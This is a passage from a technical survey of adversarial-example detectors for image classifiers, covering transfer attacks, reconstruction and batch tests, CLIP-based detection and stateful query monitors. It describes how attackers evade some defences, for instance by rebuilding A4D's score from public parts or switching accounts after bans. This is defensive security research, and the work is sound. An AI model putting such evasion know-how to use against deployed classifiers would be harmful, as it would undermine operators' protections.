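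These findings suggest how such examples might get past all three kinds of detector. If a perturbation changes the parts of a picture that matter to any network, the target's activations may resemble those of a genuine image of the wrong class. The Mahalanobis distance to that class would then be small, the LID estimated from the example's neighbours would be normal, and SID's second classifier might predict the same class as the target.

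Many of the missed examples might instead have been harmless because they failed to fool the target. Researchers usually train robust CIFAR-10 models to withstand attacks of 8/255, which may be well above the training strength at which a surrogate's examples transfer best to ordinary targets. Gao and colleagues report no results from surrogates with weaker adversarial training that could settle this. The larger drop is well established, but a difference in the structure of these perturbations is only one explanation consistent with it.

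Making a surrogate more robust doesn't improve its attacks indefinitely. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and uses models from across the ranking as surrogates to attack the others. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success stayed between -0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks. Every surrogate was already defended, so this doesn't contradict the finding that slightly robust surrogates work better than naturally trained ones.

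Gao and colleagues try to explain everything with one principle, that detection gets worse as the surrogate differs more from the target. They count adversarial training and ensembles as larger differences than a change of architecture, but they don't measure the difference independently of the drop in detection it is supposed to explain. A single measure of difference may not exist. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 ordered pairs drawn from 60 classifiers of faked images. For one attack, transfer depended most on whether the two models had exactly the same backbone network, and for another on whether they shared training and pretraining data.

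### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing comparisons change several things at once. Switching to a surrogate alters the perturbation, its effect on the target's activations and how far the example lands past the decision boundary, while the detector keeps the weights it learned from white-box examples. A better experiment would fix one target and one attack, such as PGD, keep only the examples that fool the target, and change one thing at a time.

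The distance past the boundary needs a measure that works for any example. A simple one is the target's margin of error,

m(x′) = max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ᵧ

where Z(x′) are the target's logits and y is the correct class. The margin is positive when the target is wrong and grows as the wrong answer becomes more confident.

| Change | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
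| Train the detector on examples from one surrogate and test it on examples from another | The detector learned traces specific to white-box examples | Detection recovers |
| Use the same training examples, but take the activations from a separate network | The target's activations register transferred examples poorly | Detection recovers |
| Compare white-box and transferred examples with equal margins | Transferred examples lie at a different distance from the boundary | The gap in detection disappears |
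| Use surrogates of one architecture with increasingly strong adversarial training, again at equal margins | Robust surrogates produce perturbations of a different structure | Detection keeps falling as the training gets stronger |

More than one of these changes could succeed, so the experimenter should also combine the first two. If detection recovers only when both are made, the training examples and the activations each matter. If the combination also fails, transferred examples may carry less of the signal, as the Carlini-Wagner examples did for the detector that still performed poorly after retraining. The comparison at equal margins is the easiest to run first, because it needs only the target's logits on existing examples.

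## Can a detector avoid depending on the target model?

LID, the Mahalanobis detector and SID use the target model both to make the adversarial examples they learn from and to supply the activations or outputs they score. Newer designs drop one or both of these uses. Gao and colleagues built detectors that can take activations from a different network, though they still learn from attacks on the target. The batch test in *USAD* needs no adversarial examples but takes its activations from the target. A few other detectors use nothing from the target.

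### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

Gao and colleagues start with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress images and restore them. The encoder converts an image x into a distribution over short codes z, and the decoder converts a code drawn from that distribution into an image x̂. The pair learns from normal images only, by minimising

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

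The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually the standard normal, and KL measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). With a standard normal p(z), a code value with standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term if its mean is 0 and adds 2 if its mean is 2. This term, weighted by β, keeps the codes of normal images close together, and the decoder learns to turn codes from that region into normal images. The decoder was not trained to reproduce adversarial patterns, so the reconstruction should lose much of the perturbation.

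One version of the detector reconstructs the pixels. Another first applies a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The amplitude A gives the strength of each wave and the phase P gives its position. Separate autoencoders reconstruct the two. To test the amplitude, for example, the detector combines the reconstructed amplitude Aᵣ with the original phase and converts the result back into an image:

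xᵣ = F⁻¹( Aᵣ · e^(iP) )

The detector then passes both images through a network M and measures how far apart their activations are at each layer l:

eₗ = ‖Mₗ(xᵣ) − Mₗ(x)‖

A small classifier, trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images, turns this list of distances into a verdict.

M in the formula does not have to be the target model. Gao and colleagues compared the target, a ResNet18, with a separate WideResNet28 trained on the same data. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over detectors trained on six attacks. "Best older detector" is the highest AUC among LID, Mahalanobis and SID in each row.

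| Source of the test examples | Best older detector | Pixels, target's activations | Pixels, WideResNet28's | Amplitude, target's activations | Amplitude, WideResNet28's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model (white-box) | 89.02% | 91.76% | 87.08% | 92.14% | 92.91% |
| One surrogate, natural training | 80.32% | 88.94% | 88.58% | 90.02% | 92.10% |
| One surrogate, adversarial training | 60.40% | 67.25% | 71.52% | 66.67% | 72.63% |
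| Ensemble, natural training | 77.14% | 85.13% | 87.56% | 85.96% | 92.16% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | 54.78% | 51.75% | 66.51% | 52.88% | 65.47% |

Reconstruction alone raised the AUC by about 10 points on a single naturally trained surrogate but didn't help on the adversarially trained ensemble. Replacing the target's activations then added 13 to 15 points on that ensemble, which supports the idea that some transferred examples show up poorly in the target's activations. But on CIFAR-100, the same replacement lowered the AUC on the adversarially trained ensemble from 75.85% to 74.54% for pixels and from 79.75% to 77.29% for amplitude.

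The CIFAR-10 gain may have another explanation. The attacker's surrogate ensembles include a WideResNet28, the same architecture that produced the new activations, so the examples may have been partly white-box for the detector. Tests with other networks reduce this concern. On examples from the adversarially trained ensemble, the AUC was 67.26% with a ResNet34, which is not among the surrogates. It was 90.62% with SimCLR and 83.87% with MAE, both trained without class labels. But MAE reached only 73.65% on white-box examples, and SimCLR only 75.20% on examples from the naturally trained ensemble. Gao and colleagues don't say whether these figures are averages over six detectors, so they may not be directly comparable with the table.

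Examples from the single adversarially trained surrogate remained hard to detect. The phase version had the best average on CIFAR-10, 73.73%, and none of the other networks raised the average above 71%. In a separate test on the two published attacks, the best frequency detector scored 98.56% on CGAttack and 93.81% on TAIG, while the best older detectors scored 95.59% and 90.46%.

### The strength of the training examples

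These detectors still learn from white-box examples, and the choice of examples matters as much as it did for LID. On CIFAR-100, the amplitude detectors that use WideResNet28 activations average 77% on the adversarially trained ensemble. The one trained on PGD examples reaches 99.88%, but the one trained on Carlini-Wagner examples reaches only 52.54%.

The perturbation budget used in training matters too. Gao and colleagues retrained one frequency detector on PGD examples of different strengths, and the table gives its AUC on CIFAR-10.

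| Training budget | White-box | One surrogate, natural | One surrogate, adversarial | Ensemble, natural | Ensemble, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.83% | 59.97% | 75.06% | 82.61% | 87.23% |
| 4/255 | 87.19% | 76.25% | 74.91% | 94.73% | 85.67% |
| 6/255 | 92.23% | 85.30% | 75.54% | 95.80% | 77.03% |
| 8/255 | 95.41% | 91.99% | 70.66% | 92.58% | 57.41% |
| Balanced mixture | 90.06% | 83.02% | 76.14% | 95.76% | 85.99% |

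Training the detector with a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255 raised its AUC by 30 points on attacks from the adversarially trained ensemble but lowered it by 32 points on attacks from the naturally trained surrogates. The detector apparently responds to attacks from robust models much as it does to weak white-box attacks. An operator who doesn't know which surrogate the attacker used therefore can't choose the best budget.

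Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction often changes the label that the target model gives an adversarial image, but less often when the perturbation is large. The label changed for 63.91% of examples at 2/255 and 39.49% at 8/255. The balanced mixture in the last row is a compromise that includes all four strengths and gives equal weight to images whose label changes and images whose label doesn't. Its average AUC over the five settings was 86.19%, compared with 83.09% for a training set that pooled all the examples.

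A change in the label would be a poor detector on its own, because reconstruction also changed the label for 19.77% of normal images. The autoencoder removes real image detail along with perturbations, and the trained classifier has to distinguish between the two.

### MagNet and CD-VAE

MagNet, an earlier detector by Meng and Chen (2017), also looks for images that reconstruct badly, but it is trained only on normal images, so in that respect it depends less on the target model than Gao and colleagues' detectors do. Gao and colleagues point out that MagNet's "black-box" attacker still has full access to the target model, so the original tests don't measure how well MagNet detects transferred examples. They did not test MagNet themselves.

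CD-VAE (2021) uses an autoencoder for both detection and defence. Gao and colleagues argue that an operator can't simply add it to a deployed model, so they tested only its reconstruction step, inside their own detector. On the adversarially trained ensemble, their frequency autoencoder scored 78.21% and CD-VAE's scored 58.43%. On white-box examples the scores were closer, at 98.38% and 95.23%. The comparison covers only one detector, trained on DeepFool, which scored well above the 65.47% average for its version.

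### Testing many inputs at once

Statistical adversarial detection adds up the faint traces in many images by asking whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set of normal images. This is a two-sample test, and it works as follows:

1. Compute a number T that measures the difference between the reference images and the batch.
2. Pool all the images and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
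3. Compute T for the random split, and repeat this, for example, 100 times.
4. Flag the batch if its own T exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits.

If the batch is normal, the real split is just one more random split, so the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. This guarantee holds whatever T measures, but T determines the test's power, the share of adversarial batches it flags.

The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With k(x, x′) as a similarity that falls with distance, x and x′ from the reference set, and y and y′ from the batch, it is

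MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two groups of images is large when images resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. SAMMD, a test from 2021, computes MMD on features from the target classifier. According to *USAD*, MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average and often misses a change in spread when the batch is small.

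USAD replaces it with two quantities. The first, the variance discrepancy, measures how much the spread of the features differs between a reference set X of normal images and the batch Y. It equals (V(X) − V(Y))², where V(Z) is 1 minus the average similarity between members of a group Z. If the average similarity is 0.7 in X and 0.4 in Y, the values of V are 0.3 and 0.6, and the discrepancy is 0.09.

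The second quantity compares how the features respond to noise. USAD makes 200 slightly noisy copies of each image and records how the target's features vary across them, as a covariance matrix. It then compares the two groups' matrices the way MMD compares images. In a controlled example with a two-dimensional classifier, the spread measure grew when the points were more dispersed, and the noise measure grew when they moved closer to the decision boundary. In each case, the other measure hardly changed. USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to the information they share.

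The transfer experiment used batches of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A ResNet-18 supplied the features throughout, and only the attacked model changed. MMD-DUAL is a test that combines several versions of MMD.

| Model the attack was made on | SAMMD, AutoAttack | SAMMD, PGD | SAMMD, FGSM | MMD-DUAL, AutoAttack | USAD, each of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
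| ResNet-18 (white-box) | 0.995 | 0.562 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.319 | 0.769 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.199 | 0.792 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.365 | 0.403 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAMMD is not trained on adversarial examples, yet its power on AutoAttack fell from 0.995 to below 0.4, so avoiding white-box training examples is not enough to prevent a drop. USAD uses the same target model but flagged every batch, so the choice of measure also matters.

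A power of 1.000 is the maximum, so it can't show whether transferred examples are harder for USAD to detect. Smaller or diluted batches would show this, but the tests with such batches used white-box attacks.

The results also suggest that USAD may not need the target's own features. On BIM examples crafted with white-box access to the WideResNet-28, USAD's power was 0.860 with features from that network and 1.000 with features from the ResNet-18. The paper treats the ResNet-18 as the protected model in the transfer test, but the result would be the same for the same images if the ResNet-18 only supplied features. An operator could perhaps use features from a sensitive network instead of the target's.

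### What a batch cannot reveal

An alarm from USAD means the batch as a whole differs from the reference set, but it doesn't identify the adversarial images or show how many there are. If 5 of 50 inputs are attacks and the operator refuses the whole batch, it also rejects 45 legitimate inputs. USAD can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the statistic, but the false alarm guarantee doesn't cover that ranking. The paper recommends following an alarm with a detector for single images, so the operator still needs one that works on transferred examples.

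The test also weakens quickly when attacks are rare. With white-box PGD at 8/255 and 100 reference images, its power depended on the share of attacks in the batch:

| Share of attacks | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

Larger batches help less than their size suggests. The test's effective sample size is nm / (n + m) for n reference images and a batch of m. With n = 100, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91. If the share of attacks in the batch halves, detecting them requires about four times the effective sample size, so an operator who expects few attacks needs a much larger reference set as well as larger batches.

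If one in every 10,000 inputs is an attack, a batch of 50 would rarely contain more than one. USAD flags batches with one attack 5% of the time, no more often than normal batches. In a stream of a million inputs, it would falsely flag about 1,000 of the 20,000 batches. Batch testing therefore suits an operator who expects concentrated attacks or is checking a whole dataset from an unreliable supplier.

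A harmless change in the inputs can also cause a false alarm. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of normal pictures built to resemble CIFAR-10, the spread measure flagged 9.75% of batches and the noise measure 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%. With the thresholds reset to flag only 1% of these batches, both measures still caught over 99% of white-box PGD batches.

### Detectors that never use the target

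*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* trains a detector and scores inputs without using the target model. The adversarial examples for training come from PGD on a different model. The detector is a network of three small layers with about 5,900 parameters. Each layer has an "energy" E, the mean absolute value of its outputs. Training minimises (E − 0.1)² for normal images and (E − λ)² for adversarial ones, with λ set to 0.9, 1.3 and 2.3 in the successive layers. Each layer trains in turn while the earlier ones stay fixed, so the gap between normal and adversarial energies widens from layer to layer. The detector flags an input if its final energy exceeds that of 95% of a sample of 200 normal images.

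On CIFAR-100, detectors trained on one of three architectures and tested on attacks from another scored 98% on PGD at 8/255 in every combination, but only 75% to 79% on AutoAttack. The paper calls these figures AUCs, but they change with the threshold, which a true AUC can't do, so they seem to describe the single threshold in use. The area under a curve with one threshold is (1 + d − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 5% caps this area at 97.5%, which matches the 98% reported for many attacks. A score of 79% would then mean a detection rate of about 63%, and 75% would mean about 55%.

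The paper also reports H, the share of attacked images that are both undetected and harmful. The target here is a VGG19, and the transferred examples come from a MobileNet-v2.

| Attack | Transferred, no detector | Transferred, with detector | White-box, no detector | White-box, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 54% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 63% | 0% | 100% | 39% |
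| AutoAttack | 69% | 28% | 100% | 39% |
| FAB | 78% | 72% | 99% | 92% |

In every row, transferred examples did the same harm as white-box ones or less. The figures without a detector overstate the harm from the attacks, because the VGG19 misclassifies 41% of normal images even without an attack. Adding the detector only slightly reduced the share of normal images that the system accepted and classified correctly, from 59% to 56%.

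The detector almost always missed FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, because such small changes barely affect the energy. It caught nearly all images with added Gaussian noise, which the paper counts as an attack. Unlike LID, Mahalanobis and SID, it isn't trained to accept noisy images, so it may reject many of the grainy photographs that users send.

A4D, from Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, needs no adversarial examples to compute its score. CLIP can match an image with any sentence, not just a class name, and A4D uses ten sentences such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It measures their similarity to 200 normal images from the dataset, and finds the weighted combination along which those similarities vary most. For a new image with similarity uⱼ to sentence j, the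 score is

s = Σⱼ vⱼ · (uⱼ − meanⱼ) / sdⱼ

where vⱼ is the weight of the sentence, and the mean and standard deviation come from the normal images. With just two sentences, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and similarities that lie 2 and 1 standard deviations above normal, the score would be 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.

This score depends only on the image, so an image made to attack one classifier gets the same score whichever classifier the attacker sends it to. The AUCs for attacks on four classifiers, all on Tiny-ImageNet, are therefore also transfer results, though they might change if the test included only images that fool a given target. The last row is for a simple wavelet estimate of the image's noise, which uses no trained network.

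| Detector and attacked model | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4D, Wide ResNet | 99.64% | 99.67% | 99.75% | 78.03% | 77.55% |
| A4D, ResNet34 | 94.70% | 98.01% | 96.79% | 86.27% | 85.64% |
| A4D, DeiT-Small | 99.24% | 98.16% | 98.39% | 77.31% | 78.62% |
| A4D, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.80% | 95.38% | 97.87% | 62.83% | 63.47% |
| Wavelet estimate, Wide ResNet | 99.64% | 97.43% | 97.68% | 50.48% | 50.11% |

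The wavelet estimate nearly matched A4D on FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, so much of A4D's success there comes from detecting noise. A4D had a clearer advantage on the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, where the wavelet estimate performed at about chance level, though these were also A4D's weakest results. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these two attacks tend to follow the edges in the image, while those from the other attacks look more like random noise.

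A4D's design also relied on known attacks, although the method is called "zero-shot". Krakover and colleagues picked the sentences by hand, based on how well they separated normal from adversarial images in a validation set. The choice matters, since the plain sentence "A noisy image" didn't work for any attack. They also used adversarial images to choose the weighting method, and the validation AUCs for DeiT-Small are identical to the final results. The detector may do somewhat worse on attacks that weren't used in its design.

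*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces large detection networks with a classifier of 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Its input is 51 measurements of the image, mostly of frequencies and brightness gradients. When the classifier was trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, its accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The data included DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial images. Like the energy detector, FeatureLens needs adversarial examples but no access to the target model.

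### Small changes and robust surrogates

Detectors that use only the image have difficulty with very small perturbations. This may matter less for transfer attacks than for white-box ones, because such small changes often fail to transfer. Some still do, however, and the transferred FAB examples raised the VGG19's error rate from its normal 41% to 78%.

Adversarially trained surrogates could be a bigger problem. Perturbations made on robust networks may follow the structure of the image, and A4D is weakest on perturbations that follow edges. Neither Krakover and colleagues' main experiments nor the transfer tests of the energy detector include an adversarially trained surrogate. Gao and colleagues tested such surrogates and found that attacks made on them were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. Until someone runs the same test on A4D and the energy detector, their high AUCs on ordinary surrogates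 don't show that they do better than reconstruction.

The designs also differ in what an operator must supply and pay for.

| Detector | Data needed | Work for each input | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, Gao and colleagues | Normal images for the autoencoder, and attacks made on the target | Reconstruct the image and run a network on both versions | Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates |
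| USAD | A reference set of normal images, 100 in several tests | Run the feature network on 200 noisy copies | Batches with few attacks |
| Energy detector | Normal images, and attacks made on another model | About 500,000 operations in a very small network | FAB, and probably grainy normal images |
| A4D | 200 normal images, plus some attacks to choose the sentences | One pass through CLIP, 0.0091 seconds on one graphics card | Small perturbations that follow edges |

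The energy detector needs the least computation, and it performed comparably when trained on only 40% of CIFAR-100. An operator can move it to another dataset by resetting the threshold on 200 normal images. USAD needs more computation because it uses noisy copies of each image. Its noise measure took 0.643 seconds for a batch of 10 images with 200 copies each. Using 100 copies cut this to 0.374 seconds with no loss of power, but with 50 copies the power fell from about 0.50 to 0.35.

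### Attackers who know of the detector

Among these designs, only USAD has published results against an adaptive attacker. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the test and used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic low. At a budget of 4/255, USAD still flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20. With the spread measure alone, detection on batches of 10 fell from 100% to 18.6%, so the noise measure was essential.

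The paper's standard iterative attacks ran for only five steps, which is very few for an attack with two goals. A 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack did much better, with USAD flagging only 44.8% of its batches even when each contained 50 images. These perturbations had an average length of 0.072, compared with about 0.87 for a change of 4/255 to every CIFAR-10 pixel value. Perturbations as small as the Carlini-Wagner ones would probably seldom transfer, so the result matters more for white-box attackers than for attackers without access to the model.

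Removing the target model from the detector may help an adaptive attacker. Pang and colleagues' attacker, who had to practise on a surrogate, often failed to evade the detector on the target. A4D lacks this protection because anyone can download CLIP, copy the ten published sentences, estimate the weights from 200 similar photographs, and compute gradients of nearly the same score the operator uses. The attacker still needs the adversarial example to transfer to fool the target model, but no longer relies on transfer to evade the detector. An operator could make this harder by keeping the feature network or the sentences secret.

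## Does monitoring a sequence of queries catch black-box attackers?

A query attack typically submits many near-copies of one image, often thousands. Each copy may look harmless on its own, but ordinary users seldom send so many, so an operator who keeps a record of past submissions can look for them. Researchers call this stateful detection because the verdict on an image depends on earlier submissions.

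*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why an attack's queries lie close together. The attack advances in small steps, and when the target returns only labels, the attacker has to sample many points around the current image to find which direction helps. On ImageNet, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

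### Fifty near neighbours

The monitor that Chen and colleagues built works on one account at a time:

1. A small network E encodes each submitted image as 256 numbers.
2. The system stores the encoding in the account's history.
3. For each new image, the system computes the average distance from its encoding to the 50 nearest stored ones.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the image, clears the history and cancels the account.

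The encoder is needed because raw pixel values are a poor measure of similarity. A slight rotation changes most of them but leaves the content the same. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to minimise

L = ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xₚ)‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖E(xⱼ) − E(xₙ)‖²)

where xᵢ and xₚ are two versions of one picture, and xⱼ and xₙ are different pictures. The first term pulls versions of the same picture together. The second pushes different pictures apart until their squared distance reaches 10. Two different pictures at distance 2 add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, and at distance 4 they add nothing.

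Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived in random order. They chose 50 neighbours as a compromise. Using more allows a looser threshold at the same false alarm rate, but the monitor can't raise an alarm until the history holds that many images.

They tested two attacks that use only the target's labels. NES, which estimates the gradient from random points near the image, needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary towards the original image, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible when the detector clears its query history after each alarm.

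Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each alarm. The monitor's protection therefore depends on how much a new account costs. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker switches accounts after each ban. The monitor refuses 6 of the 328 queries, and the model's answers to the other 322 are enough to complete the attack.

### One match is enough

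Blacklight, the monitor designed by Li and colleagues, compares each query with those from all accounts and refuses suspicious queries instead of banning users. Pooling the accounts makes the search much larger. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour search took about 240 times as long as classifying the new image. Blacklight avoids this search by using hashes, short codes that a computer can look up in nearly the same time however many it has stored. For each image, it does the following:

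1. Add a secret random pattern to the pixel values and round the results to coarse steps of 50.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments for a CIFAR-10 picture.
3. Compute a hash of each segment and keep the top 50 in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. Refuse the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

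The rounding is essential because a hash changes completely if any value in its segment changes. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by one brightness step, only about 2% of the rounded values change. A segment of 20 values has a more than 60% chance of staying the same, so the two fingerprints should share about 30 of their 50 hashes. Blacklight also needs to sort the hashes, because if it kept a random 50 of the 3,053, even two identical images would share fewer than one on average.

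Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks on four datasets. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack finished, after an average of 2 to 42 queries depending on the attack and dataset. It flagged at least 96.8% of the queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack, for which it flagged about 64% on the three datasets with smaller images. When the system refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. The false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the four test sets, but ranged from 0.03% to 1.01% on Flickr photographs, depending on the subject.

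Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to comparing encodings in *AdvQDet*. They tuned CLIP's image encoder to give different versions of a picture, including adversarial ones, nearly the same encoding. The monitor flags a query if its cosine similarity to any stored query, from any user, exceeds 0.9, or 0.95 for small images. The system can then return its earlier answer to the similar image, so the attacker learns nothing new.

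Against seven attacks on five datasets, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. It needed 2.66 queries on average, and no attack succeeded. In the same tests, Blacklight detected 49% within three queries and 50% within five, and needed 27.12 on average. The difference is mostly in speed. For example, Blacklight detected none of the HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 within five queries, but it detected them after seven on average, and none succeeded. It did worst against the Boundary Attack on larger photographs, where detection took over 200 queries on three datasets and up to 15% of attacks succeeded.

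Detection speed matters most against attacks that need few queries. Square Attack needed only 17 queries on average to fool Wang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model. A monitor that needs 50 neighbouring queries before it can flag an attack would usually be too late, but Blacklight and AdvQDet both flagged Square Attack at the second query.

All three designs need a manageable amount of storage. An encoding from Chen and colleagues' monitor takes 512 bytes, a Blacklight fingerprint 1,600 and an AdvQDet encoding 2,048. Wang and colleagues calculate that storing 100 million queries would take about 191 GB, or half that at lower numerical precision. They also found that a graphics card could compare one query with a million stored ones in 8.29 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect operators to clear the records every day or two, which limits the total.

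Wang and colleagues and *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) both report that attackers who know they are being monitored have sharply reduced the detection rates of several of these designs.

### Honest users with similar pictures

Monitoring for similar queries can cause false alarms, because a security camera also sends thousands of near-identical images. When Li and colleagues tried an ordinary perceptual hash, which is designed to match altered copies of a picture, it flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the conflict between detection and false alarms as fundamental to monitors that rely on similarity. AdvQDet may be prone to false alarms too, since its encoder learns to ignore differences between versions of a picture. Wang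 and colleagues' three performance measures don't include a false alarm rate.

Two recent monitors use more than similarity. One, by Park and colleagues, computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes δᵢ₋₁ and δᵢ, where δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ is the change from one query image to the next. Suppose an attacker adds fresh random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image in three successive queries. The changes are then u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of values, random noise patterns are almost perpendicular and equal in length, so the cosine is very close to −0.5. The cosines from attacks therefore peak sharply at a few values, while those from ordinary photographs are widely spread.

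A small network classifies a histogram of the last 256 cosines. It detected each of six attacks at least 99.42% of the time and raised false alarms on only 0.03% of shuffled ImageNet photographs. On near-identical film frames, however, the false alarm rate was 17.99%, which is lower than Blacklight's 25.47% but still far too high for a service that processes video. The histogram covers 258 queries, so an attack that uses fewer fills only part of it.

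Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, add a test of the target model's confidence. Their monitor first groups similar queries, using hashes much as Blacklight does but with coarser rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the monitor takes the class the model predicted for the first query and lists the model's confidence in that class for every query in the group. This confidence tends to drift as an attacker makes progress, whereas it should fluctuate at random if the queries come from a camera pointed at an unchanging scene. The operator can run this test even if the service returns only labels to its users.

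The Ljung-Box test, a standard test for such patterns, measures the drift with

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between confidence values k queries apart. With 15 queries and only k = 1, a correlation of 0.7 gives Q = 8.9. Random fluctuations would produce a value that high about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 gives Q = 0.18, which chance would exceed 67% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%.

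Lee, Fang and Chang compared their monitor with Blacklight on 100 sequences of each kind per dataset, each 50 queries long. The table gives the number of sequences flagged. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

| Monitor and dataset | Attacks | Random photographs | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
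| Blacklight tuned, CIFAR-10 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee, Fang and Chang, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight tuned, ImageNet | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee, Fang and Chang, ImageNet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores probably overstate how well the new monitor would work in practice. In a test that hid attacks in a longer stream of ordinary images, 6% of the queries it flagged on ImageNet were benign, compared with 42% for Blacklight's default settings. A scene that changes gradually, such as a street at dusk, could also make the confidence drift without any attack. The extra test also slows detection, which takes an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The monitor used only about 25 megabytes of memory for streams of some 30,000 queries.

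### A single submission

All these monitors need earlier queries for comparison. Blacklight and AdvQDet need one, Chen and colleagues' monitor needs 50, and Lee, Fang and Chang's test needs a group of at least 15. In an earlier version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues (2020) shortened five attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each. Blacklight's detection rate was at least 89% for every attack with 50 queries left, but ranged from 31% to 100% with 10 left.

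They also simulated attackers who had the target's exact gradient at every query. PGD then needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks. A transfer attacker needs no queries to make the example, so the target may receive only a single image that resembles no earlier query. Chen and colleagues write that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", their term for attacks prepared offline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for AdvQDet.

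A monitor could still limit a transfer attacker who fails and retries with the same picture, because the second version would closely resemble the first. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time, but a monitor that refused every version after the first would hold the attacker to 20%. The real benefit would be smaller because attempts on one picture are not independent. The monitor would not help against an attacker who can use any picture and starts with a new one each time.

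Wang and colleagues suggest covering the gap with detectors designed for white-box adversarial examples. LID, Mahalanobis and SID are weak choices for this because all three performed worse on transferred examples.

Chen and colleagues combined their monitor with black-box adversarial training on examples from several models. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with examples from a separate surrogate, with perturbations limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training cut the success rate of transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, and of high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples from 59.1% to 16.4%. The FGSM rate after training is no higher than the model's error rate on unaltered images, which the training raised from 7.8% to 14.6%. The monitor still detected query attacks on the trained model, raising hundreds of alarms for each successful NES or Boundary attack. Sitawarin and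 colleagues similarly designed PubDef for transfer attacks and assumed that other measures would stop query attacks.

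## How much protection does adversarial training on transferred examples give by itself?

Adversarial training on examples from other models can prevent most of the harm from transfer attacks, provided the attacker's surrogate model resembles those used in training. PubDef, a defence trained this way, classifies 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, compared with 68.8% for ordinary adversarial training. PubDef gives little protection against query attacks and none against white-box attacks.

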